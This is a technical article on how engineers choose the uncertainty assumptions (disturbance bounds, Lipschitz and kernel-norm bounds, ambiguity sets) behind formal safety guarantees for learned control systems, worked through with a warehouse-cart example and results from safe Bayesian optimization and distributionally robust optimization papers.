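# Choosing the Uncertainty Assumptions Behind Formal Safety Guarantees for Learned Systems

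## What a safety guarantee assumes

A formal safety guarantee is a proof that a system will avoid some unacceptable condition, such as a drone hitting the ground or a car getting too close to the one in front. In a learned system, data determines part of the behaviour. The learned part may be a neural network that steers, or a model of the machine's motion fitted to recorded trips. Such a model is never exact. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, describes two ways to represent the model's error in a proof, either as a disturbance of limited size or as a probabilistic description of what may go wrong. Either way, somebody has to decide how wrong the model may be, and that decision defines an assumed set, the collection of disturbances, functions or probability distributions that the guarantee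 covers.

A small example shows most of what is at stake. A cart follows a line on a warehouse floor, and e(k) is its distance from the line at step k, in metres. At every step the steering removes a fifth of the error, while bumps and slopes add a push w(k):

e(k+1) = 0.8 e(k) + w(k).

The error must stay below 1 metre because there are shelves at that distance. The operators have logged 200 values of |w|, the largest of which is 0.12 metres.

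### From the model to the machine

A proof about this equation is not yet a proof about the cart. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the missing step for cyber-physical systems, machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. They distinguish four things: the real system, the environment it runs in, the model that stands for it in the analysis, and the offline material behind the model, such as training data and calibration logs. An abstract guarantee is a property of the model and the offline material alone. An operational guarantee is a falsifiable statement about the real system in its real environment. An assumption may refer to all four, and it must be the kind of statement that could turn out true and could turn out false. The three fit together as follows:

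The operational guarantee holds for the machine if the abstract guarantee holds for the model and the assumption relating the model to the world is true.

Mathematics can settle whether the abstract guarantee holds, but not whether its assumption is true, because the assumption is partly about the physical world. If the assumption is false, nothing follows from the guarantee about whether the machine is safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", the assumption that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. Engineers can test this assumption, and when it fails they can no longer trust the confidence levels they computed from the old data. Li and colleagues do not count "the environment behaves reasonably" as an assumption, since nobody could say what would violate it.

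### Where the number 5 comes from

Suppose no push on the cart exceeds a bound W, so |w(k)| ≤ W at every step. If the error is at most 5W now, then at the next step it is at most 0.8 × 5W + W, which is 5W again. An error that starts inside this band therefore never leaves it. Control theorists call such a band forward invariant.

The factor 5 comes from adding up the remaining effects of past pushes. The effect of each push shrinks by a fifth per step, so the worst case for a cart that starts on the line is a push of size W in the same direction at every step. The error then climbs towards W(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = W/(1 − 0.8) = 5W without reaching it. Safety is therefore provable exactly when W ≤ 0.2. With W = 0.15, the error stays within 0.75 metres. With any W above 0.2, repeated pushes of size W in the same direction eventually carry the cart into the shelves, so no proof of safety is possible.

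The same result has a more general form, which Schoellig and colleagues present under the name input-to-state stability. For the cart it reads

|e(k)| ≤ 0.8ᵏ |e(0)| + 5 × (the largest push so far).

The effect of the starting position fades over time, while the effect of the pushes remains in proportion to their size. This inequality holds for the equation whatever the pushes are, but the 1 metre figure does not appear in it. It becomes a safety guarantee only when someone substitutes a number for "the largest push", and that number comes from outside the mathematics.

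The interval from −0.15 to 0.15 is a disturbance set, which contains the values the disturbance may take. An ambiguity set contains probability distributions instead. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines it as "a family of probability distributions on a common measurable space". The designer assumes that the true distribution belongs to this family but doesn't know which member it is. Both kinds of set usually have a centre and a size. The centre is the nominal model, the best single estimate. For the cart, this is the equation with w set to zero. For an ambiguity set, it is the distribution that gives each of the 200 logged values a probability of 1/200. The size is the radius, which is 0.15 for the interval. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), the ambiguity set contains every distribution whose discrepancy from the nominal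 one is below a chosen number, and the learner picks the decision whose average loss is lowest under the worst distribution in the set.

### What the set has to cover

Reality can depart from the nominal model for three quite different reasons, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Sampling error arises because data are finite. The largest of the 200 logged pushes was 0.12 metres, but the next one may be larger even if nothing about the cart or the floor has changed. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a central difficulty of proving anything from recorded behaviour, because a finite record cannot contain everything the system might do. A flight experiment in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example.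 A quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, learned a bound on the forces missing from its model as it flew. After 10 seconds, the bound was based on too few measurements, and the region marked as safe was too large. After 20 seconds, the region was smaller and more accurate. More data of the same kind removes sampling error, at least in the long run.

Distribution shift is a change in the source of the data. If the operators logged the pushes on a dry floor and the cart now runs on a wet one, ten thousand more dry-floor values will make the estimate more precise for the dry floor but won't correct it for the wet one.

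When a model leaves out a real effect, the equation itself is wrong. Suppose a loaded cart steers more sluggishly, so the true factor is 0.9 instead of 0.8, while the pushes from the floor stay within 0.12. Anyone who keeps the old equation must count the difference, 0.1 e(k), as part of the disturbance. This difference grows with the error, so a log taken near the line would barely show it. The true worst case is now 0.12/(1 − 0.9) = 1.2 metres, and a steady push of 0.12 takes the cart past 1 metre at the eighteenth step. The added disturbance depends on the error rather than being random noise, and Fisac and colleagues accordingly model theirs as a fixed but unknown function of the system's state. Samari and colleagues consider the size of such a mismatch difficult to quantify.

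Designers often combine all of this into one set. Schoellig and colleagues collect model error and external disturbance in the single term w. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses one learned bound to account for physical disturbances, mismatch between model and machine, and errors in estimating the disturbance. *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2020) replaces a neural network controller with polynomials that are easier to analyse, and adds the approximation error to the external disturbance. Combining these uncertainties is mathematically sound and keeps proofs short, but a radius justified as an allowance for sampling error may end up being used to cover a wet floor and a heavy load as well.

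### Outside the set

If the designer assumes W = 0.15 and a push of 0.25 arrives, the outcome depends on how long the push lasts. If it acts at every step from rest, the error after k steps is 1.25(1 − 0.8ᵏ), which is 0.99 metres at the seventh step and 1.04 at the eighth, when the cart hits the shelves. If it acts only once, the error is 0.25 metres, then falls to 0.20 and 0.16, so nobody notices. Even a cart already at 0.75 metres, the edge of its guaranteed band, stays clear of the shelves through three such pushes in a row and hits them only on the fourth.

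When disturbances leave the assumed set, the proof therefore no longer applies, but the system may still stay safe. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation with controllers they designed for a cruise-control system and for an oscillator, a standard nonlinear test case. They doubled the disturbance, taking it beyond the value in the design, and every run under their method stayed safe. They attribute this to their conservative calculation, which finds only part of the region that is actually safe, and they warn that this is "not always guaranteed".

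Fisac and colleagues flew a quadrotor on the assumption that unmodelled vertical accelerations would stay within ±2 metres per second squared, a range they considered conservative. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan that stood on the ground and pointed sideways and slightly up. The quadrotor used some of its control effort to hold its position against the wind, and this affected its vertical motion as a force missing from the model. It hit the ground repeatedly. In a second flight, with a component that compared the measured disturbance with the assumed range, the quadrotor moved out of the windy region and did not crash. Both flights used the computed safety controller, but in the first the quadrotor had no way to detect that the assumption had failed.

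### Too small and too large

Fisac and colleagues point out that assuming a very large set shrinks the region in which the system may operate and so restricts what it can learn. But if the set fails to capture the true behaviour, the guarantees may not apply to the real system.

If the assumed disturbance set is too small, the design can exclude the true system before it ever runs. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, use an assumed disturbance bound to decide which models are compatible with the data, then design a controller for all the models that remain. Suppose the designer of the cart does not know that its factor is 0.8, and sees the error move from 0.50 to 0.46 metres. If pushes can reach 0.12, any factor between 0.68 and 1.16 could have produced this change. If the designer assumes that pushes never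 exceed 0.05, the compatible factors run only from 0.82 to 1.02, which excludes the true value because the real push was 0.06. Theorems proved for the remaining models would still be correct, but they would not apply to the real cart.

If the disturbance set is too large, no controller will work. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for a disturbance size beyond which no control law can keep a linear system within its limits. For the cart, with no steering to spare beyond what the factor 0.8 already includes, the formula gives (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 metres, the threshold found above. Spare steering of 0.1 metres per step would raise it to 0.3. In systems whose errors grow when left alone, the tolerable disturbance depends on the strength of the actuators and hardly at all on the room available. If the cart's factor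 were 1.1, with the same 0.1 metres of steering, no controller could handle pushes above 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09 metres, even if the shelves were moved back ten metres.

Sometimes the uncertainty set is too large only because of the method of proof. When Wang and colleagues approximated one of their neural controllers with a single low-degree polynomial, the error bound was 0.27 (on a scale where control inputs run from −1 to 1), and the computation returned an empty safe region. Dividing the state space into three parts, with a polynomial for each, cut the bound to 0.102 and produced a usable region for the same controller and oscillator. An empty result may therefore reflect a crude analysis rather than an unsafe system, and a finer analysis can sometimes recover a guarantee lost to a cautious assumption.

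For the cart, the log rules out any W below 0.12 and the shelves rule out any W above 0.2, but there is no basis yet for choosing a value within that range. A designer who wants a guarantee has an incentive to pick whatever value makes the proof succeed, and the proof will look the same whether the designer chose the value for that reason or based it on evidence.

### Which assumptions researchers state

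Published papers often do little to help readers tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues, for example, devote one sentence to the origin of their disturbance bound, mentioning sensor noise figures, analyses of variance or quantiles, and historical experience. Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, the study of checks and safeguards during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags. The shares below are of the 637 tags assigned, not of the assumptions.

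| Kind of assumption | What it concerns | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | environment, people, faults, simulators and other fixed tools | 19.0% |
| Physical | dynamics, actuator limits, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensors, and perception software that interprets their output | 8.5% |

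Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for feasibility or performance guarantees, although a missed obstacle is an obvious way for a safe controller to cause a crash. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rarer still, with two tags that together made up about 4% of the total. They mostly described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input. More often, the papers treated a network like any other smooth function. If such a guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was at fault, because no one specified what it had to do.

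The assumption behind a safety guarantee can be exact enough to check. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof for systems that lose sensor readings. The proof assumes a limit on how many readings go missing in any window of a given length, and an operator can check this by counting the missing readings.

These percentages describe a sample of papers and should be treated with some caution. The coding was manual, and some assumptions about sensors or networks may have been counted under the broad tag for system abstraction. Li and colleagues concede that their selection probably over-represents modelling and verification. Page limits may also explain some of the gaps, so an assumption that a paper omits may still have been part of the engineering work.

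Their recommendations include a wording for guarantees that rest on data. It separates the chance that the collected data was misleading from the chance that a given run fails even when the data was not misleading. For the cart, the guarantee might be that, for at least 95 in 100 logs collected this way, the resulting design keeps at least 99% of runs below 1 metre. This wording makes the claim clear, but both figures still depend on the runs taking place on the kind of floor where the operators collected the log.

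## Hard bounds from physics, data and smoothness

The cart's designer needs to choose a value of W between 0.12 and 0.2 metres and justify it. A hard bound is a value that engineers assume no push exceeds. They derive such bounds from the physics of the machine, from its records, or from assumptions about the form and smoothness of what they don't know.

### Physical limits and the largest reading

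A physical argument adds up everything that could push the cart. Suppose the building specification allows ridges that throw the cart 0.10 metres sideways and slopes that add at most 0.05 metres per step. Then W is 0.15, and the designer needs no log. The argument depends on a complete list of causes. Loose wheels, for example, might add another 0.06 metres. Including them raises the total to 0.21 and the proof fails, even if the worst ridge, slope and wheel never coincide. A designer who forgets the wheels can complete the proof, but only by using a W that is too small. The range that Fisac and colleagues assumed for their quadrotor also looked generous, but it proved too narrow when they switched on a fan.

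The quickest way to set a bound from a log is to take the largest value and add a margin. For the cart, adding 25% to 0.12 metres gives 0.15. This needs no physics, but the margin is a guess about pushes that nobody recorded, and the largest of 200 readings can at most be used to estimate how often later pushes will exceed it. The method is safer when it is possible to sample everywhere. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) needed the steepest slope of test functions they had generated themselves, so they computed the slope on a fine grid, took the maximum and added 10%. Their margin only had to cover the gaps between neighbouring grid points. The cart's margin must also cover parts of the floor the cart has never crossed, where the pushes may be largest.

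### Keeping every model that fits the data

Set-membership estimation, the method Wei and colleagues use, turns a bound on the disturbance into a bound on the model. If the cart's factor a is unknown and pushes never exceed W, each recorded step from a positive error e(k) to e(k+1) leaves the factors

(e(k+1) − W)/e(k) ≤ a ≤ (e(k+1) + W)/e(k).

With W = 0.12, the step from 0.50 to 0.46 metres leaves factors from 0.68 to 1.16 possible, as calculated earlier. A factor above 1 would make the error grow by itself, so the designer can't yet guarantee that the error stays bounded. Suppose the next step takes the cart from 0.46 to 0.27 metres. That step allows factors from 0.326 to 0.848, so only those between 0.68 and 0.848 fit both steps. Even at 0.848, the error stays within 0.12/(1 − 0.848) = 0.79 metres, so these two steps are enough to guarantee a bound.

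Each range has width 2W/e(k), which is 0.48 for a step that starts at 0.50 metres and 4.8 for one that starts at 0.05 metres. A cautious operator who keeps the cart close to the line therefore learns almost nothing about the cart's factor.

Many design methods require a single model, so the designer picks one and treats the remaining uncertainty as disturbance, as Schoellig and colleagues do. The middle of the range above is 0.764, and the true factor differs from it by at most 0.084. Since the error must stay below 1 metre, this difference adds at most 0.084 metres to each push, for a total of 0.204 metres. This simpler calculation widens the guaranteed band from 0.79 metres to 0.204/(1 − 0.764) = 0.86 metres.

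The method requires knowing the bound W and the form of the equation in advance. The equation assumes a single factor, so it does not fit a log that mixes loaded and empty runs. More data can reveal that W is too small, as it does for the earlier bound of 0.05. With that bound, the second step allows only factors from 0.48 to 0.70, and none of these are in the range left by the first step.

### Limits on how fast a function can change

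The same idea works without an equation if the designer can limit how steep the unknown function is. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for all x and x′.

If f has Lipschitz constant L, and a sensor measures f(x) as y with noise of at most E, then f(x′) is at least y − E − L|x − x′|. Each reading therefore rules out all values below a cone that peaks at y − E above x. Fiedler and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Mario Milanese and Carlo Novara with explicitly introducing this approach and popularising it in control engineering.

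Suppose the cart's steering removes a share g = 0.2 of the error at each step, and its operators want to tune g. They apply a steady push of 0.12 metres and measure the clearance between the cart and the shelves to within 0.05 metres. They want at least 0.10 metres of true clearance in every trial. At g = 0.2 they measure 0.40 metres. If they know that clearance changes by at most L = 6 metres per unit of g, they may move g by (0.40 − 0.05 − 0.10)/6 = 0.042 in either direction. The true clearance, which they don't know, is 1 − 0.12/g metres, so every setting in this range is safe. If they had assumed L = 2, the same calculation would have let them move g by 0.125, down to 0.075, where the cart hits the shelves.

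For a neural network, engineers can compute or enforce such a constant. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, with common activation functions, multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers' weight matrices gives an upper bound on L. Training can rescale the weights to keep this product small. However, the bound limits the slope of the learned model, not of the real system, and a smooth network can be a poor model of a system whose output changes sharply.

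### How SafeOpt decides what is safe to try

Tuning the cart is a small example of safe Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting of a machine in few trials by fitting a statistical model after each trial and using it to choose the next. The safe version also requires every trial to stay at or above a threshold h, which for the cart is 0.10 metres of clearance. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Engineers have since used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers and deep brain stimulation.

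SafeOpt's statistical model is Gaussian process regression. This starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how closely the values of f at two inputs should agree before anyone has measured either. With the usual kernels, agreement falls from 1 for identical inputs towards 0 for distant ones, over a distance known as the length scale. After a series of readings y, the prediction at x has

mean μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

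variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₓ,

where K contains the kernel values between measured inputs, kₓ those between x and the measured inputs, and λ is the noise variance used in the fit. Take a single reading of 2, with λ = 0.01. At the measured input the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation 0.10. Where the kernel value is 0.5, the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation 0.87. Far away, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The readings affect the mean but do not appear in the variance. As long as the kernel stays fixed, readings that jump about wildly produce an interval no wider than readings that barely move.

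SafeOpt uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x). Setting β = 2 may look like the familiar 95% rule, but that rule applies to one input at a time, and only if f really is a random draw from the model. A safety proof treats f as fixed and needs the interval to contain it at every input and after every trial, since one gap is enough to let an unsafe setting through. Fiedler and colleagues review several values of β that achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ. One that is easy to compute, for λ up to 1, is

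β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

R limits how widely the noise scatters. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel defines. This norm measures how large and how abrupt a function is, relative to the chosen kernel. For a function built from kernel-shaped bumps with heights αᵢ at points xᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. One bump of height 3 has norm 3. If two inputs have kernel value 0.9, the smoothest function that equals 3 at both has a norm of about 3.1, but any function that equals 3 at the first and −3 at the second has a norm of at least 13.4.

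The lower end of the interval decides what SafeOpt may try. It begins with a few settings known to be safe. A new setting x′ joins them if some x already on the list satisfies

μ(x) − βσ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

The algorithm considers the settings in this safe set that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow, and tries whichever has the widest interval. It never tries a setting outside the safe set, so if L is correct, it can try an unsafe setting only when an interval fails to contain f.

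### Unsafe runs in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of set β by a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical values were too cautious or too hard to compute. They then tested how much this choice matters.

Their first test checked only the interval. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed inside the interval with β = 2. On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so some functions failed far more often than others. The design probably explains part of this, because the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1 while the grid ran from −2 to 2. Far from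 any data the interval is ±2, and whether a function stays within that has little to do with the noise.

They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, with a correct slope bound and a safety threshold slightly below the function's average. With β = 2, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With β computed from the formula using the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, none did. When the formula instead used a norm bound of 2.5, which is too small, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ = 0.01 should allow no more than about 100.

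These counts come from the worst of 100 functions. The results below cover all 100 and include LoSBO, the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Share of possible gain reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
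| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the norm bound of 2.5, the average is below the 1% that δ allows, but this doesn't show that the guarantee held. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and someone tuning a real machine has only one function.

The table also shows why choosing a very large norm bound doesn't solve the problem. A larger B widens the interval everywhere and lowers its lower end, until SafeOpt can't certify any setting beyond its starting points. The true bound of 10 prevented almost a third of runs from starting, and doubling it to 20 prevented more than two-thirds. It is also hard to know what counts as very large. An engineer can say that a push of 5 metres per step would be absurd for the cart, but few could say whether a norm of 50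 is.

Even a correct norm is not enough if the kernel is wrong, because the norm is defined for a particular kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues kept the true norm but made the length scale four times too long, about one in ten runs became unsafe again. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, and these can't both be right.) Schoellig and colleagues show the same effect with a car that learns the height of the ground from measurements with a gap in the middle. With badly chosen kernel settings, the model's interval across the gap is narrow and doesn't contain the true height.

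### Assumptions an engineer can judge

Fiedler and colleagues argue against the norm bound because SafeOpt is meant for machines and patients where a single unsafe trial is unacceptable. Practitioners therefore cannot tune β or B by trial and error, and every number that safety depends on has to come from prior knowledge before the first trial. The researchers review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation or the limit of quantities computed at finitely many points. Some of these help intuition and some yield lower bounds, but they know of none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. They conclude that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to their knowledge of the application.

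Their replacement, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization or LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After a reading y at x, a new setting x′ becomes safe if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

This is the cone from the clearance example. The bound holds because f(x) is at least y − E, and f can't fall by more than L|x − x′| between x and x′. If L and E are correct, it holds with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad kernel or an arbitrary β can only slow the search. LoSBO ran with β = 2 in the experiments above, the same value that made SafeOpt unsafe.

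The experiments test LoSBO under favourable conditions. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the functions themselves, and every starting point was above the threshold by at least E, which is why LoSBO was almost always able to start exploring. When they deliberately gave the algorithms wrong settings, they varied the kernel but not the slope bound. The zero in the table therefore confirms the proof, but it doesn't measure how often engineers would choose a correct L. LoSBO also needs a hard limit E on the noise, whereas SafeOpt's theory covers normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best safely reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they encountered none.

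How to choose L depends on the machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulation, and leave it to practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from trials on the machine doesn't solve the problem, as the 2024 paper points out, because those trials would already have to be safe.

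### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that engineers usually don't know the slope or the noise limit either, and they prefer to keep the norm and estimate it as trials accumulate. The obvious estimate, the norm of the fitted mean, is unsafe because it approaches the true norm from below. Their algorithm therefore generates thousands of random functions that fit the readings so far, computes the norm of each, and requires B to be at least the average norm plus an allowance for the finite number of functions. In one example with a true norm of 1, B had to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

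The allowance is standard statistics. The new assumption is that the true norm does not exceed the average norm of the random functions. The data do not guarantee this, because the average depends on how the programmer generates the functions, particularly the range from which the algorithm draws the heights of their bumps. The programmer has to choose this range even with no idea of the true norm. The paper acknowledges that some functions violate the assumption, most likely when the true norm is very large, readings are few and the range is too small.

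Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, replace the average with a ranking. They generate 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm, discard nearly 80 of the largest and use the largest remaining norm, unless a neural network's estimate is higher. They assume that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, with 99% confidence, the bound is large enough with probability at least 90%. Combined with δ = 0.01, this guarantees a safe run with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is weak for a machine that must not fail once. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice, but those functions were much like the ones it generates for comparison, since both were sums of randomly placed bumps. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials,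 none of which was unsafe.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that the function on a real machine is fixed, that nobody can draw more like it from nature, and that choosing a random generator amounts to choosing a prior, a probability distribution over functions held before seeing data. It argues that anyone who assumes a tight norm bound in advance also imposes prior knowledge, without letting the data correct it. This is a fair point against SafeOpt but a weaker one against LoSBO. The objection to the norm was that engineers can't judge it, and they are hardly better placed to judge whether their machine resembles a random sum of bumps. The cart's operators can at least argue about whether LoSBO's bound, 6 metres of clearance per unit of steering, is plausible.

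Both papers estimate the norm separately in different regions, which improves on a single bound for the whole range of settings. This helps because unsafe regions are often the roughest. The cart's clearance changes by 3 metres per unit of g at the current setting of 0.2 and by 48 metres per unit at 0.05, so one constant that covers both would permit only tiny steps in the region where the operators work. The same reasoning applies to Lipschitz bounds.

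Another way to avoid the norm is to allow some unsafe trials. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) adjusts its interval according to the errors it observes, and keeps the share of unsafe trials below a rate the user chooses, whatever the shape of the safety function. The rate can't be zero, and if the safety readings are noisy, the user must also know a bound on how often large noise occurs. This guarantee may suit a search for new materials, where an unsafe trial might spoil one sample. For the cart, a rate of 5% over 100 trials permits up to five in which the clearance falls below the limit, and the cart could hit the shelves in some of them.

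## Ambiguity sets: which distributions they let in

A hard bound of 0.15 metres has to cover a cart that meets a push of that size at every step, however unlikely that is. The 200 logged readings also show how often small and large pushes occur. An ambiguity set can use this information, because its members are whole probability distributions. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then looks for the decision x that solves

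min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)].

Here 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, Z is the uncertain quantity, and ℓ(x, Z) is the loss of decision x under outcome Z. For the cart, x could be the share of the error that the steering removes, and Z the pushes the cart receives in one working day. If the loss is 1 on days when the cart hits the shelves and 0 on other days, the expected loss is the probability of a collision on a given day.

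*Distributionally Robust Optimization* places this problem between two older ones. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the problem becomes stochastic programming, which assumes that distribution is correct. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on some disturbance set, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst value, which is equivalent to assuming only a hard bound on the disturbance.

### Fixing a few averages

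A moment set contains every distribution for which the expected value of a chosen function f falls in a permitted range F:

𝒫 = {P : E_P[f(Z)] ∈ F}.

Suppose the cart's logged pushes average 0.04 metres. Among all distributions with this average, the probability of a push of 0.2 metres or more can be as high as 0.04/0.2, or 20%. The distribution that reaches this limit assigns 80% probability to no push and 20% to a push of exactly 0.2 metres.

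The designer can instead fix the mean and standard deviation. If the mean push is zero and the standard deviation is 0.05 metres, a push of 0.2 metres is four standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability of a push at least that large, in either direction, to 1/4², or 6.25%. A distribution with 93.75% of its probability at zero and 3.125% at 0.2 metres on each side reaches this limit. The set also includes the normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, under which such pushes have a probability of about 1 in 16,000.

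The log is enough to rule out the distribution with only three values. If it were the true one and the readings were independent, the chance of seeing no push of 0.2 metres in 200 readings would be about 1 in 400,000. The moment set still includes it, and will however long the log grows. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a version that Delage and Ye proposed in 2010, which allows for sampling error in the estimated mean and covariance. That version still includes distributions with implausible shapes.

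### Reweighting the log

Other sets contain every distribution within a radius r of a nominal one, usually the equally weighted log. These sets differ in how they measure distance. A φ-divergence compares weights. If a distribution gives reading i the weight qᵢ, its divergence from the 200 readings is

D(q) = (1/200) Σ φ(200 qᵢ).

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives φ(t) = t ln t for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence.

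Suppose 20 of the readings come from a rough aisle, and the cart begins to cross it twice as often, so the aisle's share of the readings rises from 10% to 20%. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old one is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.044, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.11. For either divergence, a ball with that radius contains this change and any other reweighting whose divergence is no larger.

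Such a ball contains only reweightings of the logged readings. The log has no push of 0.13 metres, and with either function, giving that push any weight makes the divergence infinite. This is because φ(t)/t grows without limit, and that ratio determines how much the divergence rises when probability is added where the nominal distribution has none. The most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one reading and has a KL divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3, so a ball of that radius contains every reweighting. No distribution in the ball includes a push larger than 0.12 metres, so the cart's proof succeeds, with an error of at most 0.6 metres, whether the designer sets the radius at 5.3 or at 5,000.

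*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that a KL ball around discrete data contains no continuous distributions. If pushes vary continuously, the ball therefore never contains the true distribution. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) raises the same problem for rare events, since an event that has not occurred in the data has probability zero under every distribution in the ball.

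A designer can avoid this by centring the ball on a smooth curve fitted to the log. Larger pushes then become possible, but the choice of curve largely determines how likely they are. Some other divergences also allow unseen values. Total variation, for example, measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It ignores how far the probability moves, so moving 2% of it to 0.13 metres counts as the same distance from the log as moving 2% to 13 metres.

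### Moving probability over a distance

Wasserstein distances take account of how far probability moves. They treat a distribution as a pile of sand and measure the cheapest way to rearrange it into another:

W₁(P, Q) = min over π of E_π|z − z′|,

where π ranges over the joint distributions in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. Moving 2% of the probability by 0.1 metres costs 0.002 metres.

Even a ball of radius 0.005 metres around the cart's log contains distributions that give 2% of their probability to pushes of 0.25 metres. If all of that probability is moved from readings of zero, the distance from the log is only 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 metres. One push in fifty would then exceed the 0.2 metres at which the cart's proof fails. By the same arithmetic, the ball contains distributions with 0.1% of their probability at 5 metres, and for a push of any size, it contains some distribution that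 gives that push a small probability.

With this ball, it is impossible to prove that the cart never reaches the shelves, but the ball does limit the average push and the probability of large pushes. The average push can be at most 0.005 metres larger than in the log, which adds 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 metres to the bound on the cart's average error. Since no reading exceeds 0.12 metres, probability has to move at least 0.08 metres to reach 0.2 metres, so pushes of 0.2 metres or more can have a probability of at most 0.005/0.08, or about 6%.

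Other versions of the distance penalise long moves more heavily. The type-p distance averages the pth power of each move and takes the pth root, and the type-∞ distance is the longest move. The table compares them for a log whose four largest readings are all 0.12 metres and together hold 2% of the probability.

| How the set measures distance | Smallest radius that admits 2% at 0.25 metres | Largest push in a ball of radius 0.005 |
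|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared divergence | no radius does | 0.12 metres |
| Wasserstein, type 1 | 0.0026 | no limit |
| Wasserstein, type 2 | 0.018 | no limit |
| Average of the longest 5% of moves | 0.052 | no limit |
| Wasserstein, type ∞ | 0.13 | 0.125 metres |

The measure in the fourth row belongs to a family that Li and Mao (2022) propose in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They want a compromise between type-1 balls, which can contain distributions too spread out to be believable, and balls of type 2 and above, which exclude every distribution with infinite variance. Infinite-variance distributions matter in finance, where rare losses can be enormous.

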